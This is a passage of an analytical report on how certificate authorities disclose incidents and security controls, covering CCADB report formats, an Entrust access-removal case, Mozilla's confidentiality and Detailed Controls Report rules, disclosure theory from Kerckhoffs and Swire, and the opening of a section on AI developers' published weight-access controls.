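The root cause analysis explains what each contributing factor was, when it arose, why nobody detected it earlier and how it interacted with the others. In the Let's Encrypt incident, a developer typed one wrong letter in a command, but the report also identified three other factors: developers had prepared releases by hand since 2015, the build process never checked that the code had passed review, and a faulty script let the release through even though its tests had failed. Readers can tell from such an analysis whether the CA has found the weaknesses in its system or has only identified who made the last mistake.

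A section on lessons covers what went well, what did not and "where we got lucky". The last heading is for anything that limited the damage but can't be counted on next time. Let's Encrypt was lucky that the unreviewed change only removed unused code. Sectigo was lucky that the late criminal record checks found nothing. Without this heading, readers could easily mistake a lack of harm for evidence of good controls.

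Every problem listed under the causes or under "what didn't go well" needs at least one action item. The CA classifies each action as preventing, mitigating or detecting future incidents, links it to a cause, and gives a due date and current status. It also sets criteria for judging whether the action worked, preferably with evidence the public can check. Let's Encrypt's criterion for one fix was that pushing an unreviewed release to a test copy of its code would cause an error. CFCA's criterion for its new incident-handling plan was "Internal Policy Development & Issuance", which would confirm only that it had written a plan.

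If an incident affects fewer than 10,000 certificates, the CA must include a table in the report's appendix with each certificate's serial number, domain names, dates and revocation status. For larger incidents, it may provide a list of links instead.

### A former administrator at Entrust

*Entrust: Incomplete privileged access removal within 24 hours* (Morton, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Entrust discovered that a former system administrator still had access to part of its infrastructure. The CA/Browser Forum's network security rules require a CA to disable all of a person's privileged access within 24 hours of their leaving.

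The administrator's last day was 17 April. Entrust removed their physical access, company accounts and devices on time, but missed one permission on an "out-of-band" network management system, which administrators use to reach network equipment over a separate connection. Staff found the permission on 21 May during a quarterly access review and removed it 22 minutes later. That evening they checked the audit logs and found no unauthorised access. Entrust published its preliminary report on 23 May, within the 72-hour limit.

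Morton identified two contributing factors. Entrust had introduced the management system in August 2023 but had not added it to the list of permissions to remove when someone left, and nobody with that permission had left before this administrator. A single employee also carried out and checked the whole removal. Entrust responded by listing every permission, requiring a second person to review each removal and checking access monthly instead of quarterly.

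| Subject | What Entrust published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| The person | An infrastructure employee in the System Administrator role, and their last day | Name and team |
| The system | Its general type, when Entrust introduced it, and that it gave no access to certificate issuance | Product, supplier, network layout and the equipment it managed |
| The permission | That it stayed active until 21 May | What its holder could have viewed or changed |
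| The search for misuse | When staff reviewed the logs, and the result | Which logs they used and what they looked for |
| The new controls | A second reviewer, an explicit list of permissions and monthly reviews | The list itself |

Most of these omissions matter little, because readers can understand the failure and judge the remedy without the name of the administrator or the product. The missing information about the permission matters more. Entrust said that the system could not reach certificate issuance, but did not say whether someone could have used it to alter the network around the issuing systems. It also said that no unauthorised access had been possible, but readers had only its word for this, and the CCADB guidelines warn against claims that nobody can corroborate.

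Entrust left the "where we got lucky" section blank, though it could have mentioned that the quarterly review took place only 34 days after the administrator left. Someone who left just after a review could have kept the permission for about three months. Monthly reviews shorten that period, but they can still find a leftover permission weeks after the 24-hour limit, so compliance depends mainly on the second reviewer. Entrust planned to judge whether adding that reviewer worked by the results of its own monthly reviews, which outsiders cannot see.

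The report also gives two different times for the discovery, 20:15 UTC in its summary and 17:59 in its timeline, which puts the removal of access at 18:21. This may be a slip, and it does not change the substance. Nobody asked about it, or about anything else, before the report was due to close on 1 July, so public access to a report does not guarantee that anyone will examine it closely.

### How the format developed

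The format began as advice from Mozilla. On 31 August 2017, Markham circulated *Responding to a Misissuance* (2017), guidance for CAs that had issued certificates in breach of the rules. Three weeks later, in *Incident Report format* (2017), Markham observed that CAs were already using the guidance's list of topics as a template. Ryan Sleevi, another participant, objected that the list focused on faulty certificates and neglected other failures. Sleevi also said that CAs' timelines tended to start when someone reported a problem, but should start with its cause. Markham broadened the guidance and renamed it to cover all incidents.

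An older version of Mozilla's page asked for seven things: how the CA learned of the problem, a timeline, whether it had stopped issuing faulty certificates, a summary of those certificates, their full data, an explanation of the cause and a list of remedies. These questions fit some incidents poorly. Firmaprofesional (2020) reported that a data centre's maintenance team controlled the key to the rack holding the CA's equipment, but it still had to say whether it had stopped issuing certificates with "the problem".

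Version 1.0 of the CCADB guidelines, from February 2023, copied Mozilla's format and left enforcement to each root program, according to the announcement of the updated policy. Clint Wilson asked for improvements that July. Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt replied with a ready-made template that included the heading on luck, which is common in engineers' reviews of software failures. He also wanted report writers to look for weaknesses in systems without blaming individuals, but admitted that even at Let's Encrypt, fear of criticism made writing a public report nerve-wracking. The steering committee adopted much of his proposal in version 2.0 that October, along with the 72-hour deadline.

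Version 3.0 followed in March 2025. Dickson (2024) had proposed it in *Further Improving the CCADB Incident Reporting Guidelines* to clarify the difference between preliminary and full reports, improve the analysis of causes, track CAs' commitments and standardise how reports are closed. Sandy Balzer of SwissSign, a Swiss CA, replied that the existing format provided the necessary information and that industries such as aviation get quicker reports by keeping them simple. Balzer also feared that lawyers would end up writing the reports. Shaver answered that aviation's thorough investigations were an argument for more rigour, and that CAs had been poor at choosing remedies and following up. Balzer later added that more detail would give others more statements to misread, and suggested that experts could assess reports before publication, as in aviation.

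Balzer's concern about lawyers was reasonable, since a public admission can harm a company. But holding reports back for experts would have delayed the kind of public questioning that led to another safeguard at Let's Encrypt.

Version 3.2 gave auditors a larger role in the process. Dickson (2026) proposed clarifying that CAs must report every audit finding as an incident, and describing how auditors could take part. Some CAs still misjudged the rule. In July 2026, ANF AC (2026) had to open an extra incident after Google's root program noticed that it had wrongly assessed whether three findings were reportable. Auditors can inspect access records and logs that the public never sees. By checking incident reports against this evidence, they could test a claim such as Entrust's that nobody had used the former administrator's permission.

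## What certificate authorities may keep confidential

Mozilla lets a CA keep some security details out of public documents, but it limits what the CA may omit and requires the CA to share some of the omitted details in confidence.

### The security exemption

Section 3.3.1 of Mozilla's policy lets a CA leave information out of its certification practice statement (CPS) if publishing it "would reasonably be expected to materially increase risk" to the CA's systems or facilities. A technically competent reviewer must still be able to understand the CA's implementation commitments and assess whether the CA follows the rules.

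The exemption covers only security, so a CA cannot use it to hide a practice that is embarrassing or commercially valuable. Even when a full description of a control would help an intruder, the CA has to find a safer description that still shows a reviewer how it meets the requirement.

The CA decides what is too dangerous to publish. Mozilla does not require it to mark what it leaves out, so readers may not know that anything is missing. The limits on blank sections and "No Stipulation" give readers some protection, because a CA that has a rule but wants to keep the details secret must still write something about the subject.

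### What to withhold and what to state

Mozilla's *CP/CPS Documentation Guidance* gives examples of what a CA should generally not publish. They include passwords, private keys, detailed network configurations, internal network addresses and details of vulnerabilities that would help someone break in. They also include exploit paths (the steps an attacker could follow), physical security details that would help an intruder, and sensitive procedures for responding to incidents.

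A CA that withholds such details still has to state what it commits to doing. In Mozilla's example, a CA need not publish a network diagram of the systems that issue certificates, but readers should be able to tell that it restricts access to those systems, monitors them, requires multi-factor authentication where applicable, and logs privileged actions, which only administrators and others with special permissions can take.

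Under Mozilla's *CA/Audit Statements*, an auditor's public statement also doesn't need to identify what type of facility each site is, such as a data centre, a site with an active signing key or a store for an encrypted backup of one. If a CA has several facilities in one state or province, the statement can call them "Facility 1" and "Facility 2", but it must make clear whether the auditors covered them all. Readers can count the sites and see whether the audit missed any without learning which one holds the keys.

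A CA may also keep its internal manuals confidential. Mozilla's *CP/CPS Documentation Frequently Asked Questions* adds that these manuals should not be the only place where a reviewer can learn how the CA meets a requirement. Mozilla does not expect a CA to name its software or suppliers unless readers need the names to understand its practices. It does expect a CA to explain when it may make important exceptions to its normal procedures and who can approve them.

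A CA could meet the minimum in the network example with four sentences that would be true of almost any competent company, and a bare statement that monitoring is in place is close to the vague wording that Mozilla discourages elsewhere. But a CA must still make explicit, bounded and verifiable commitments about practices that materially affect how it issues certificates. Mozilla's model sentence about reviewing access rights "at least quarterly" gives a figure without revealing anything about the network, so a CA that withholds its network diagram has no obvious reason to withhold the frequency of its access reviews.

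Mozilla expects a CPS to cover key management, but it does not say whether a CA should publish how many people it takes to use a signing key. Readers of the Let's Encrypt CPS can at least tell from the phrase "multiple people" that one person cannot act alone. Let's Encrypt could claim the exemption for the exact number only if publishing it would materially increase the risk.

### Which events need a private report

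If a CA publishes a newly discovered weakness at once, attackers may use it before the CA can fix it. But if the CA tells nobody, as DigiNotar did at first, browser makers cannot protect their users.

CAs must now report serious weaknesses and attacks to Mozilla in a secure bug, a report in the Bugzilla tracker that only authorised people can read. Mozilla's *CA/Communications* lists security vulnerability reporting among the main changes planned for version 2.9 of the policy in September 2023.

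A CA must file a secure bug about any vulnerability or security incident that could seriously damage the trustworthiness of certificates. Mozilla gives examples of events on both sides of the line:

| The CA must report | The CA ordinarily need not report |
|---|---|
| Someone gained unauthorised access to the CA's systems, private keys or user credentials | Someone tried to break in and failed |
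| Ransomware damaged sensitive CA data beyond recovery | A brief attack slowed a non-critical system |
| A persistent, skilled attacker is confirmed to be targeting the CA's systems | Someone scanned the network without compromising anything |
| The CA has a critical software vulnerability | A non-critical system has a minor configuration error |

An event can qualify even if it does not directly affect the issuing of certificates. For example, a serious weakness in the service that tells browsers about revoked certificates would count. A large company does not have to report every security incident in an unrelated department, but it has to consider whether an attacker could move from there into the CA, as DigiNotar's intruder did from the company's web servers.

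The CA judges whether an event is significant, using factors such as its duration, the certificates affected, the likely attacker and the chance that the damage will spread. Mozilla can question that judgement once it has a report. If the CA wrongly judges an event minor and files no report, Mozilla may never hear of it unless an auditor or another outsider notices.

Entrust probably would not have needed to file a secure bug for the former administrator's leftover permission, because it fits Mozilla's description of a minor policy violation. The permission was already gone when Entrust published its incident report, so readers could not have exploited it.

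### What goes into a secure bug and who can read it

The CA must notify Mozilla as soon as possible, and within 24 hours after it identifies the problem or an outsider reports it. The deadline for a first public report is 72 hours. A CA must also file a secure bug if it revokes an intermediate certificate because of a security concern.

Mozilla asks for more sensitive information here than a CA would normally publish. The CA describes the affected systems, how the attacker first got in, how they moved through the network and, if known, who they were. It names any outside investigators or police forces that helped. It also recommends what Mozilla should do, such as having Firefox stop trusting one of the CA's own root certificates after a certain date.

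To keep the report private, the CA must tick the box labelled "CA Program Security" on the Bugzilla form. The CCADB guidelines warn that the report is public if the CA leaves every security box empty. Members of the selected security group and anyone on the bug's copy list can read a secure bug. Mozilla may add representatives of other root programs to that list, and it advises the CA to check the list for people who should not be there. The CA must also make sure that the other root programs know about the incident.

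### The public report that follows

Mozilla's policy requires a secure bug "additionally, and not in lieu of" public incident reporting. However, if the CA's public report fully explains the root causes and the plan for fixing them, the CA does not have to repeat them in the secure bug.

Mozilla and the CCADB differ on how a CA reports publicly on an incident filed as a secure bug. Mozilla says that the CA should open a separate report after resolving the incident, with only sanitised information that the CA has reviewed to make sure it reveals no confidential details. Under the CCADB guidelines, the CA must either file a new public report or ask for the secure bug itself to become public once it has mitigated the security risk, which may be before the incident is resolved.

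Readers would learn more from the converted bug, because it would show what the CA told browser makers while the problem was still dangerous, whereas a new report shows what the CA chose to disclose afterwards. But a CA that expected its first notice to become public might write it less frankly. A CA can satisfy both sets of instructions by filing a new report, so most will probably do that. The new report has to follow the CCADB template, so a one-paragraph notice would not be enough.

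The rules are less clear on whether the 72-hour deadline for public reporting pauses while the weakness is still open. Mozilla requires the private report in addition to the public one, which suggests that the deadline does not pause, but the CCADB's instructions imply that the public report can wait until the CA has mitigated the risk. A cautious CA could publish a preliminary report on time and keep the exploitable details in the secure bug, since a preliminary report does not have to explain how an attack worked.

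If a CA never publishes its account of a secure bug, only the root programs, which can read the bug, are likely to notice, so the arrangement depends on them. Outsiders can remind a CA that its public report is late, as they did with CFCA, but only if they know the incident happened.

### Detailed Controls Reports

A Detailed Controls Report (DCR) is a confidential report in which an outside auditor describes a CA's controls and how the auditor tested them. Mozilla will require one from every CA whose root certificates Firefox trusts for websites. The requirement applies to annual audit periods that start on or after 1 July 2027, so the first full-year reports cannot appear before mid-2028. The CA still needs its ordinary audits, and the auditor can prepare the DCR alongside them.

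The auditor must describe the CA's systems and their boundaries, list the requirements that apply and match each control to those requirements. The report must explain what the auditor tested, when, how extensively and with what results. It must identify the evidence, assess whether the controls were well designed and worked throughout the period, and state anything the tests did not cover. A separate company that runs an intermediate CA under its own management needs its own DCR.

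Mozilla's *Detailed Controls Reports (DCR) Guidance* suggests that each description of a control should include who performs it, how often, whether it is automated and what evidence it leaves. If a CA promises in its CPS to review access rights at least quarterly, the public audit statement might show only that the CA met the criteria as a whole. In the DCR, Mozilla could read who carried out the reviews, which of them the auditor examined and whether any were missing or late.

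The auditor can also record weaknesses too small to change the overall audit opinion, according to Mozilla's *Detailed Controls Reports (DCR) Frequently Asked Questions*. This could make DCRs especially useful to an overseer, because a control's small failures can show that it is becoming unreliable before it fails badly.

Even this confidential report should normally leave out the details most useful to an intruder. Mozilla's list of these details covers passwords, cryptographic keys, firewall configurations, network addresses, source code and reports of penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into a system. Mozilla needs to know which systems perform the important functions and where the controls operate, but not the name of each server.

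### How Mozilla gets the report

CAs will not routinely submit their DCRs. Mozilla expects each CA to confirm in the CCADB that it has obtained the report and will provide it on request. After a request, the CA has 30 days to deliver it. The report can be in its original language, but the text must be searchable and suitable for machine translation.

A CA may redact passages of a DCR if disclosing them would materially increase the risk to its systems. The redactions must be narrow and clearly marked, and Mozilla must still be able to evaluate the scope, tests, findings and conclusions. Readers of a CPS, by contrast, have no guarantee that omissions will be marked.

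When a CA hires an auditor, Mozilla also requires it to make sure that the contract allows the DCR to be delivered to Mozilla. The CA may not sign any agreement, with the auditor or anyone else, that would block or materially restrict delivery. If such a restriction prevents the CA from handing over a DCR, Mozilla may treat this as a failure to meet the audit requirements.

In return, Mozilla promises that only staff who need the report for compliance work will have access to it. Mozilla will not give the report to third parties unless the law requires it or disclosure is reasonably necessary to enforce the policy. Without the second exception, Mozilla might be unable to explain why a CA's report led it to distrust that CA.

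The main weakness is that many DCRs may go unread outside the CA and its auditor. Mozilla generally expects to review them only when it has a reason, such as an incident, a compliance review or an application to join the root store. How closely it reads them will depend partly on its resources. A CA will not know in advance whether Mozilla will ask for its report, so it has some reason to correct the weaknesses its auditor finds. But the public will not see the report, so it cannot make up for a lack of attention from Mozilla.

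### What CAs said about the changes

Wilson proposed the DCR in April 2026 to fill the gaps in ordinary audit reports. Mike Shaver welcomed the idea, but Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt feared that it might "substantially increase audit costs". He also thought it went against an earlier shift from relying on outside auditors to relying on the self-assessment that each CA submits to the CCADB every year. He still expected more transparent and detailed audits to benefit the whole industry.

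The objection about cost deserves weight, particularly from a non-profit that gives its certificates away and so cannot raise prices to cover the expense. It is hard to judge how much, because neither Gable nor Wilson gave a figure for the increase.

Mozilla then surveyed the CAs about the whole draft policy and required them to answer by 27 May. After 14 replies, Wilson (2026) summarised the main concerns in *Preliminary Report*. CAs asked what a DCR had to cover, how standardised it would be and when it was due. They worried about the extra work, coordinating with auditors and differences between audit systems, and wanted clearer guidance that was consistent across root programs. Several supported the aim of greater transparency but raised practical and security concerns.

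The survey notice promised to publish the answers without the respondents' names and email addresses. Mozilla removed the companies' names as well, so readers can see the objections but not which CA made them. This may have protected candid respondents, but it makes it harder to tell whether the complaints about cost came mainly from small CAs.

On 1 June Wilson announced revisions to the draft. CAs could use reports from several audit systems, including the European ETSI system, if the reports contained the required information. This should reduce the cost for CAs whose auditors already write detailed reports. Wilson also specified that the requirement would apply to audit periods beginning on or after 1 July 2027, so a CA partway through an audit year on that date would not need a DCR for that year.

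Under the revised text, Mozilla could request existing DCRs, but CAs did not have to publish them and could make limited redactions. Wilson's April proposal had already kept DCRs out of public view. The revisions to the rules for CPSs also covered how to protect security-sensitive information. Many respondents had asked for examples instead of more rules, so Mozilla prepared the separate guidance on both kinds of document. Mozilla kept the DCR requirement itself, so any CA that does not yet have such a report still faces much of the cost.

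### Three levels of disclosure

Mozilla's rules and guidance divide information about a CA's security into three levels: public, confidential and internal. Anyone can read public information. Confidential information goes to Mozilla and sometimes to other root programs. Internal information stays with the CA, although its auditor may inspect some of it as evidence. Information can move between levels, as when a CA fixes a weakness and publishes a report on it.

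| Subject | Public | Confidential to the overseer | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to issuance systems | Multi-factor authentication is required, privileged actions are logged, and access reviews take place at least quarterly | Who carries out the reviews, how the auditor tested them and any that were missing | Passwords and other authentication secrets |
| Network | Access controls and monitoring are in place | The major systems, how they interact and where the controls operate | Network addresses, firewall rules and server names |
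| Buildings | The state or province of each site and whether the auditors covered it | Which facilities were in scope, where relevant, and the results of any tests there | Physical security details that would help an intruder |
| Weaknesses and attacks | An incident report, without details that are still dangerous | The secure bug, with the affected systems and the attacker's route | Full penetration test reports |
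| Response to incidents | General commitments, and the actions taken after a reported incident | Immediate containment steps and recommendations to root programs | Detailed response procedures, escalation routes and internal contacts |

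## When publishing a control or a lapse helps an attacker

Mozilla's examples of what a CA may withhold do not cover every case, so a CA often has to judge whether publishing a detail would help an attacker. Security writers have argued about how to make that judgement since the nineteenth century, first over military ciphers and later over software.

### What counts as an advantage

Attacker advantage is what an attacker gains from information that they lacked, could not easily have obtained another way, and can use before the defender changes the system. The address of a company's headquarters may be useful to a burglar, but publishing it gives no advantage because it is already easy to find. Publishing a password that the company cancelled last week gives no advantage either, because the password no longer works.

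Some kinds of information are much more dangerous to publish than others. Suppose a company's staff log in with passwords. Locking an account after several wrong guesses is part of the system's design, and the number of guesses, say ten, is a parameter. If the lock stops working on a server, that is a current weakness until engineers repair it, and a fixed weakness afterwards. An administrator's password is a secret, and anyone who learns it can log in.

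Publishing current weaknesses is dangerous, but defenders sometimes have to do it. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, described an outage at Microsoft that also disabled some of its security products. Microsoft's public notice listed the console that security teams use to watch for intruders and the service that checks links in emails. Within hours, criminals were sending messages that offered password resets related to the outage. They probably didn't need the notice to do this, since anyone who could not log in knew about the outage. But attackers could learn from the notice which defences were down. Customers needed the same list, because without it they might have relied on tools that were not working.

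### Kerckhoffs's principle

The best-known rule about secrecy in security is Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs stated it in a French military journal in January 1883. His article, *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six requirements, including this one, for a cipher that army commanders could use among themselves for years. It also required a key that the correspondents could remember without written notes and change whenever they wished.

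Kerckhoffs took secrecy to mean hiding the tables, code dictionaries and machines that people used to apply the cipher. The key still had to be secret. His reason was that an army that gave many officers a secret code dictionary could lose it in any engagement, even if every officer was loyal. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake two towns.

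Kerckhoffs wanted the war ministry to accept only an encryption method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He expected officers who had studied codebreaking to make fewer mistakes that give away keys. Web certificates follow the same principle, since anyone can look up how a CA's signatures work, but only the CA should have its private key.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designing ciphers, and it does not require anyone to publish the design. It also depends on having a key that is easy to replace. An organisation's security depends partly on its staff, their habits and its buildings. A company can issue a new password in a minute, but it cannot quickly replace an administrator whom criminals have learned to deceive, or move a data centre because someone has published its layout. Kerckhoffs thought it essential that armies be able to change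 their keys, but warned against counting on this during a long campaign.

His other requirements also show that he was describing a tool. He wanted a cipher that one person could operate alone, whereas a CA requires several people for its most sensitive tasks. A CA can follow his advice by building controls that would still work if an attacker knew the design, but it can't use the principle to decide whether publishing a particular fact about its staff or premises is safe.

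### Swire's model

Peter Swire, an American law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton administration, tried to reconcile two slogans in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). Computer experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War poster warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire proposed asking separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

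| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **Much help to defenders** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: weigh the two effects |
| **Little help to defenders** | Public domain: publishing changes little | Military: keep secret |

Public disclosure helps a software maker and its customers more than it helps an army. An army can reliably identify its own people, so it can tell only those who need to know and order them to improve a defence. A software maker with millions of customers cannot warn the honest ones without also informing attackers, and it cannot order any customer to act.

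Byrden (2004) objected in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security* that the contrast between the slogans was too simple, because supporters of disclosure have never wanted to disclose everything. Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), had already allowed for this by assuming that passwords and keys would stay secret even in a completely open system.

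The draft uses the example of a pit covered with leaves to explain why secrecy tends to work better in the physical world. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it is much less likely to catch someone who has seen it or heard about it from friends. Its value therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and how easily they share what they learn. The defender can restore the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones.

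Attacks on computers are often easy to repeat. Swire cited a US military report of more than 10,000 attacks a month on its systems. An army that attacks a walled city risks many lives, but a hacker can buy several copies of a program, break them at home and post the results online. Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption all have to withstand repeated attacks, so hidden tricks protect them poorly.

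Swire made an exception for surveillance. A trespasser who falls into a pit learns where it is, but may walk past a hidden camera many times without noticing it. During the First World War, British intelligence decoded a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. The British released it but made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government, so that Germany would not realise they could read its codes. The same reason for secrecy applies to a computer system that silently watches for intruders, however many times people attack it.

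Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, rejected the whole comparison. In *Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) complained that Swire used "attack" for two different activities: studying a program on one's own computer and breaking into someone else's. A researcher can restore their own copy of a program to an earlier state as often as they like. In another message, Aitel noted that people know when someone has stolen their chair but may not know when someone has hacked their computer.

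Aitel's distinction is right and makes the model more useful for judging an organisation's internal controls. Outsiders cannot buy a copy of a CA's key room to practise on, and each real attempt risks discovery, so these controls are more like those of a military base than those of mass-market software. Former employees are an exception because they may have learned the procedures while working there.

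In *Swire on Disclosure*, the security writer Adam Shostack praised Swire's model but thought that how much attackers learn is harder to estimate than Swire had suggested. A defender who underestimates this will rely on secrets that attackers have already worked out. Shostack also argued that attackers need only enough information to start trying. Swire agreed that attackers' learning is often hard to estimate, and accepted that if attackers can manage with partial information, defenders have less reason to withhold the rest.

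### A calculation with twelve paths

Swire ranked his variables only as high or low, as Shostack noted, but one example in the 2001 draft contains enough numbers for a simple formal model. In the example, a program has twelve routes into its protected code. The designer sets traps on eleven of them and leaves one free for their own use. If an intruder takes a trapped route, that copy of the program freezes permanently.

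If the intruder knows there are twelve routes, cannot tell them apart and never repeats one that has failed, the chance of finding the free route within *k* attempts is *k*/12, for *k* up to twelve. An intruder with one copy has about an 8% chance, one with six copies has a 50% chance, and one with twelve is certain to succeed. If several intruders share their results, *k* is the total number of their attempts.

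If the designer publishes which route is free, the chance of success rises to 100%. The attacker advantage from publication is therefore:

1 − *k*/12

This is 92% for an intruder with one attempt, 50% for one with six, and zero for one with twelve, although knowing the route would still save the last intruder time. Keeping the route secret therefore protects the program well against someone who gets one try, but the protection falls to almost nothing as the number of tries grows.

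Now suppose the designer picks a new free route at random after every attempt. Earlier failures no longer help the intruder, so each attempt has a one-in-twelve chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (11/12)^*k*. That is 41% after six attempts and 65% after twelve. The designer could publish the number of traps and the fact that they move without improving the intruder's odds. Only the current position of the free route has to stay secret, and because it keeps changing, the design can be public, as with Kerckhoffs's cipher.

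Publishing the design can even protect the program. Suppose an intruder gains *G* from success and loses *L* by falling into a trap. A single attempt is worth making only if *G*/12 is greater than 11*L*/12, that is, if *G* is more than eleven times *L*. People who don't know about the traps may try for a much smaller prize, and announcing the traps would deter them if they believed the announcement.

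The model leaves out the fact that some routes look more promising than others, and that moving a defence costs money and may introduce new faults. A company can vary its inspection dates or rotate duties among staff, but most of its organisation stays the same from one attack to the next. The model also leaves out the benefit of outsiders reading about the design and telling the designers about a route they had missed.

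### The case for secrecy and the replies to it

One argument for publishing little about an organisation's controls is that the details can put its staff in danger. CircleID (2021), a site for the internet industry, argued that publicly available information about organisations and their employees makes phishing possible. It advised engineers not to reveal, even in a job description, that they hold their company's master passwords. An attacker who knows which people can unlock a signing key can send them forged messages, bribe them or threaten them.

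The best reply is that insiders and capable attackers already have this information. Colleagues can see who enters the key room, and a patient outsider can learn a lot from conference talks and professional profiles. Swire thought that a defender in wartime should assume the enemy knows about any known flaw in its defences.

But not every attacker is so capable. The security experts Swire interviewed suggested that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many intruders follow someone else's instructions and get stuck if one step fails. A published list of names would save these intruders work and tell honest readers almost nothing about the quality of the controls. An organisation should keep the names private, as Entrust did in its report on the former administrator, but that is no reason to hide the roles or how many people must act together.

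Another argument for secrecy is that attackers can plan around known limits and schedules. *Tactics of Attack and Defense in Physical and Digital Environments* (Ahmad, 2010) lists the choice of time and place among an attacker's main advantages, provided the attacker picks a moment when the defender is unprepared. If a company announces that an alarm sounds after 20 failed logins to one account in an hour, an intruder can make 19 guesses an hour, or 456 a day, without setting it off. If it announces that it reviews access on the first Monday of each quarter, a departing employee can work out how long a forgotten permission is likely to last.

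But publishing a control can also deter attackers. Swire pointed out that attackers can see a high wall from far away and may decide that an attack isn't worthwhile. This works for a limit that holds even when the attacker knows about it, such as an account that locks after ten wrong guesses. It doesn't work for an alarm threshold, because an intruder who knows the threshold can stay just below it. A company can therefore advertise its locks and the existence of its alarms, but it should be careful about publishing the alarm settings. Deterrence will also do little to stop an attacker who works for a foreign government and doesn't fear arrest. In the calculation above, *L* is close to zero for such a person, so almost any prize justifies an attempt.

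Facts that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. A job advertisement might name the software a company uses, a conference talk might give the size of the team that runs it, and an incident report might reveal how often the team checks its logs. Cheynel and Levine's *Public Disclosures and Information Asymmetries* gives formal support for this concern in finance, by modelling markets in which some traders already hold private information. In some settings, a public announcement lets these traders make their private information more precise, even though it also makes the price more informative for everyone. An attacker who already has partial knowledge of a company could benefit from its publications in a similar way. The comparison doesn't show how large the benefit would be, since a company can change its defences after publishing.

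The argument that an attacker could combine a published fact with others could justify withholding almost anything, because any fact might be the one an attacker lacks. Outsiders also combine facts to correct mistakes. The researcher who compared Microsoft's CPS with its certificates could not have done so if Microsoft had kept the CPS private. A company that relies on this argument should at least be able to name the other facts and explain what attack the combination would make possible.

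It should also be able to show that its concern is about security. Swire argued in 2001 that companies with monopoly power are likely to hide more about their systems than is good for society, and that government agencies have similar incentives because they face no competition. His follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats stopping attackers and beating competitors as separate motives for secrecy. A company may have both motives for withholding the same document, but only stopping attackers supports a security exemption.

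AI tools strengthen the argument from combination. Collecting scattered facts about a company used to take a skilled person days of reading, but someone with little training can now use a language model to search years of job advertisements, talks and incident reports quickly. Swire raised a similar concern in 2004 about search engines, which he said enlarge the public domain.

When searching is easy, a company gives away little by confirming a fact that anyone could already assemble from public sources. But publishing a fact that appears nowhere else becomes more dangerous, because attackers can quickly connect it with other public information. To check for such facts before publishing, a company can give an AI tool the draft and the company's existing public material, and see what the draft adds.

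The most promising reply is that defenders can use the same AI tools to learn from each other. A CA could use one to search other CAs' incident reports and check its own systems for the same faults. The benefit depends on how fast defenders can act. According to CERIAS, Microsoft's monthly security fixes covered 1,093 vulnerabilities that November. Few companies could study that many flaws individually, and an attacker may need only one unfixed flaw. Shared learning is therefore a stronger reason to publish a lapse with a simple fix than one that other defenders would need months to fix.

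### A test for a proposed disclosure

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any detail that an organisation is thinking of publishing, in this order:

1. Is it a password, a key or another secret that would itself give access? If so, withhold it.
2. Could an attacker already obtain it cheaply? If so, publish it if readers would find it useful.
3. Can the defender remove the danger before an attacker uses the information? If so, make the change and then publish.
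4. Would a less exact statement let readers judge the control almost as well? If so, publish that statement and give the exact detail to an auditor or overseer in confidence.
5. If none of these settles the matter, does the information help defenders and the people who depend on them more than it helps attackers? Publish it only if it does.

The early questions are easier to answer with evidence than the last, which requires a judgement that a company may be tempted to make in its own favour.

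A company might discover, for example, that its email system accepts any password for one type of account. If the system runs only on its own servers, the company can repair them all and check the logs. The flaw is not a secret in the sense of the first question, and attackers may not have known about it, so the decision to publish depends on the third question. Once the company has finished the repair, it can publish the cause, the dates and the result of the log check.

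If a company sells the software, publishing a flaw can help attackers even after the company has released a repair, because each customer remains vulnerable until they install it. Granick (2004) described calls to restrict the publication of vulnerabilities so that fewer people would have the knowledge and tools to attack computers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed vulnerabilities with attacks on those disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure raised the risk of an early first attack, and attacks spread faster and reached more targets, although the total volume of attacks did not change.

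Silence would be worse, because customers would not know they had to install a repair. According to Swire, security professionals usually prepare the repair before they announce the problem. The fourth question suggests that the company can then tell customers which versions are affected, how serious the flaw is and where to get the repair, but leave out step-by-step instructions for exploiting it. It can publish a fuller account once most customers have installed the repair.

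The result is different for an alarm threshold, such as that of the company whose alarm sounds after 20 failed logins in an hour. The number is not a password, but an attacker would have trouble discovering it, because the alarm alerts the company's staff and the intruder sees no sign of it. Changing the number before publication would not help, since the attacker needs to know the current one. So the test again reaches the fourth question.

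The company can state that it monitors failed logins at all hours, that staff respond to an alarm within one hour, and that an outside tester sets off the alarm at least twice a year. Customers can hold it to these commitments, and an auditor can see how many failed logins trigger the alarm and judge whether that number is sensible. If the alarm stopped working for a month, the company could repair it and then publish the dates, cause and remedy while still keeping that number secret.

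## What AI developers publish about access to their weights

AI developers describe their weight-access controls mainly in safety frameworks and risk reports. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published one of the more detailed accounts, so its account is a good test of how close developers already come to publishing something like a certification practice statement (CPS).

### Anthropic's plan and its 2025 report

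Anthropic makes its security promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for deciding how much protection a model needs. The policy grades protection in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the baseline. At ASL-3, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

Anthropic (2026) still displays its October 2024 ASL-3 plans, which it described as non-binding, on the policy's web page. It planned to replace standing high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access that carried only the permissions needed. Researchers would get tools that worked without direct access to the weights, and security staff would plant fake weights as bait for intruders. Anthropic kept the description general to avoid weakening its defences.

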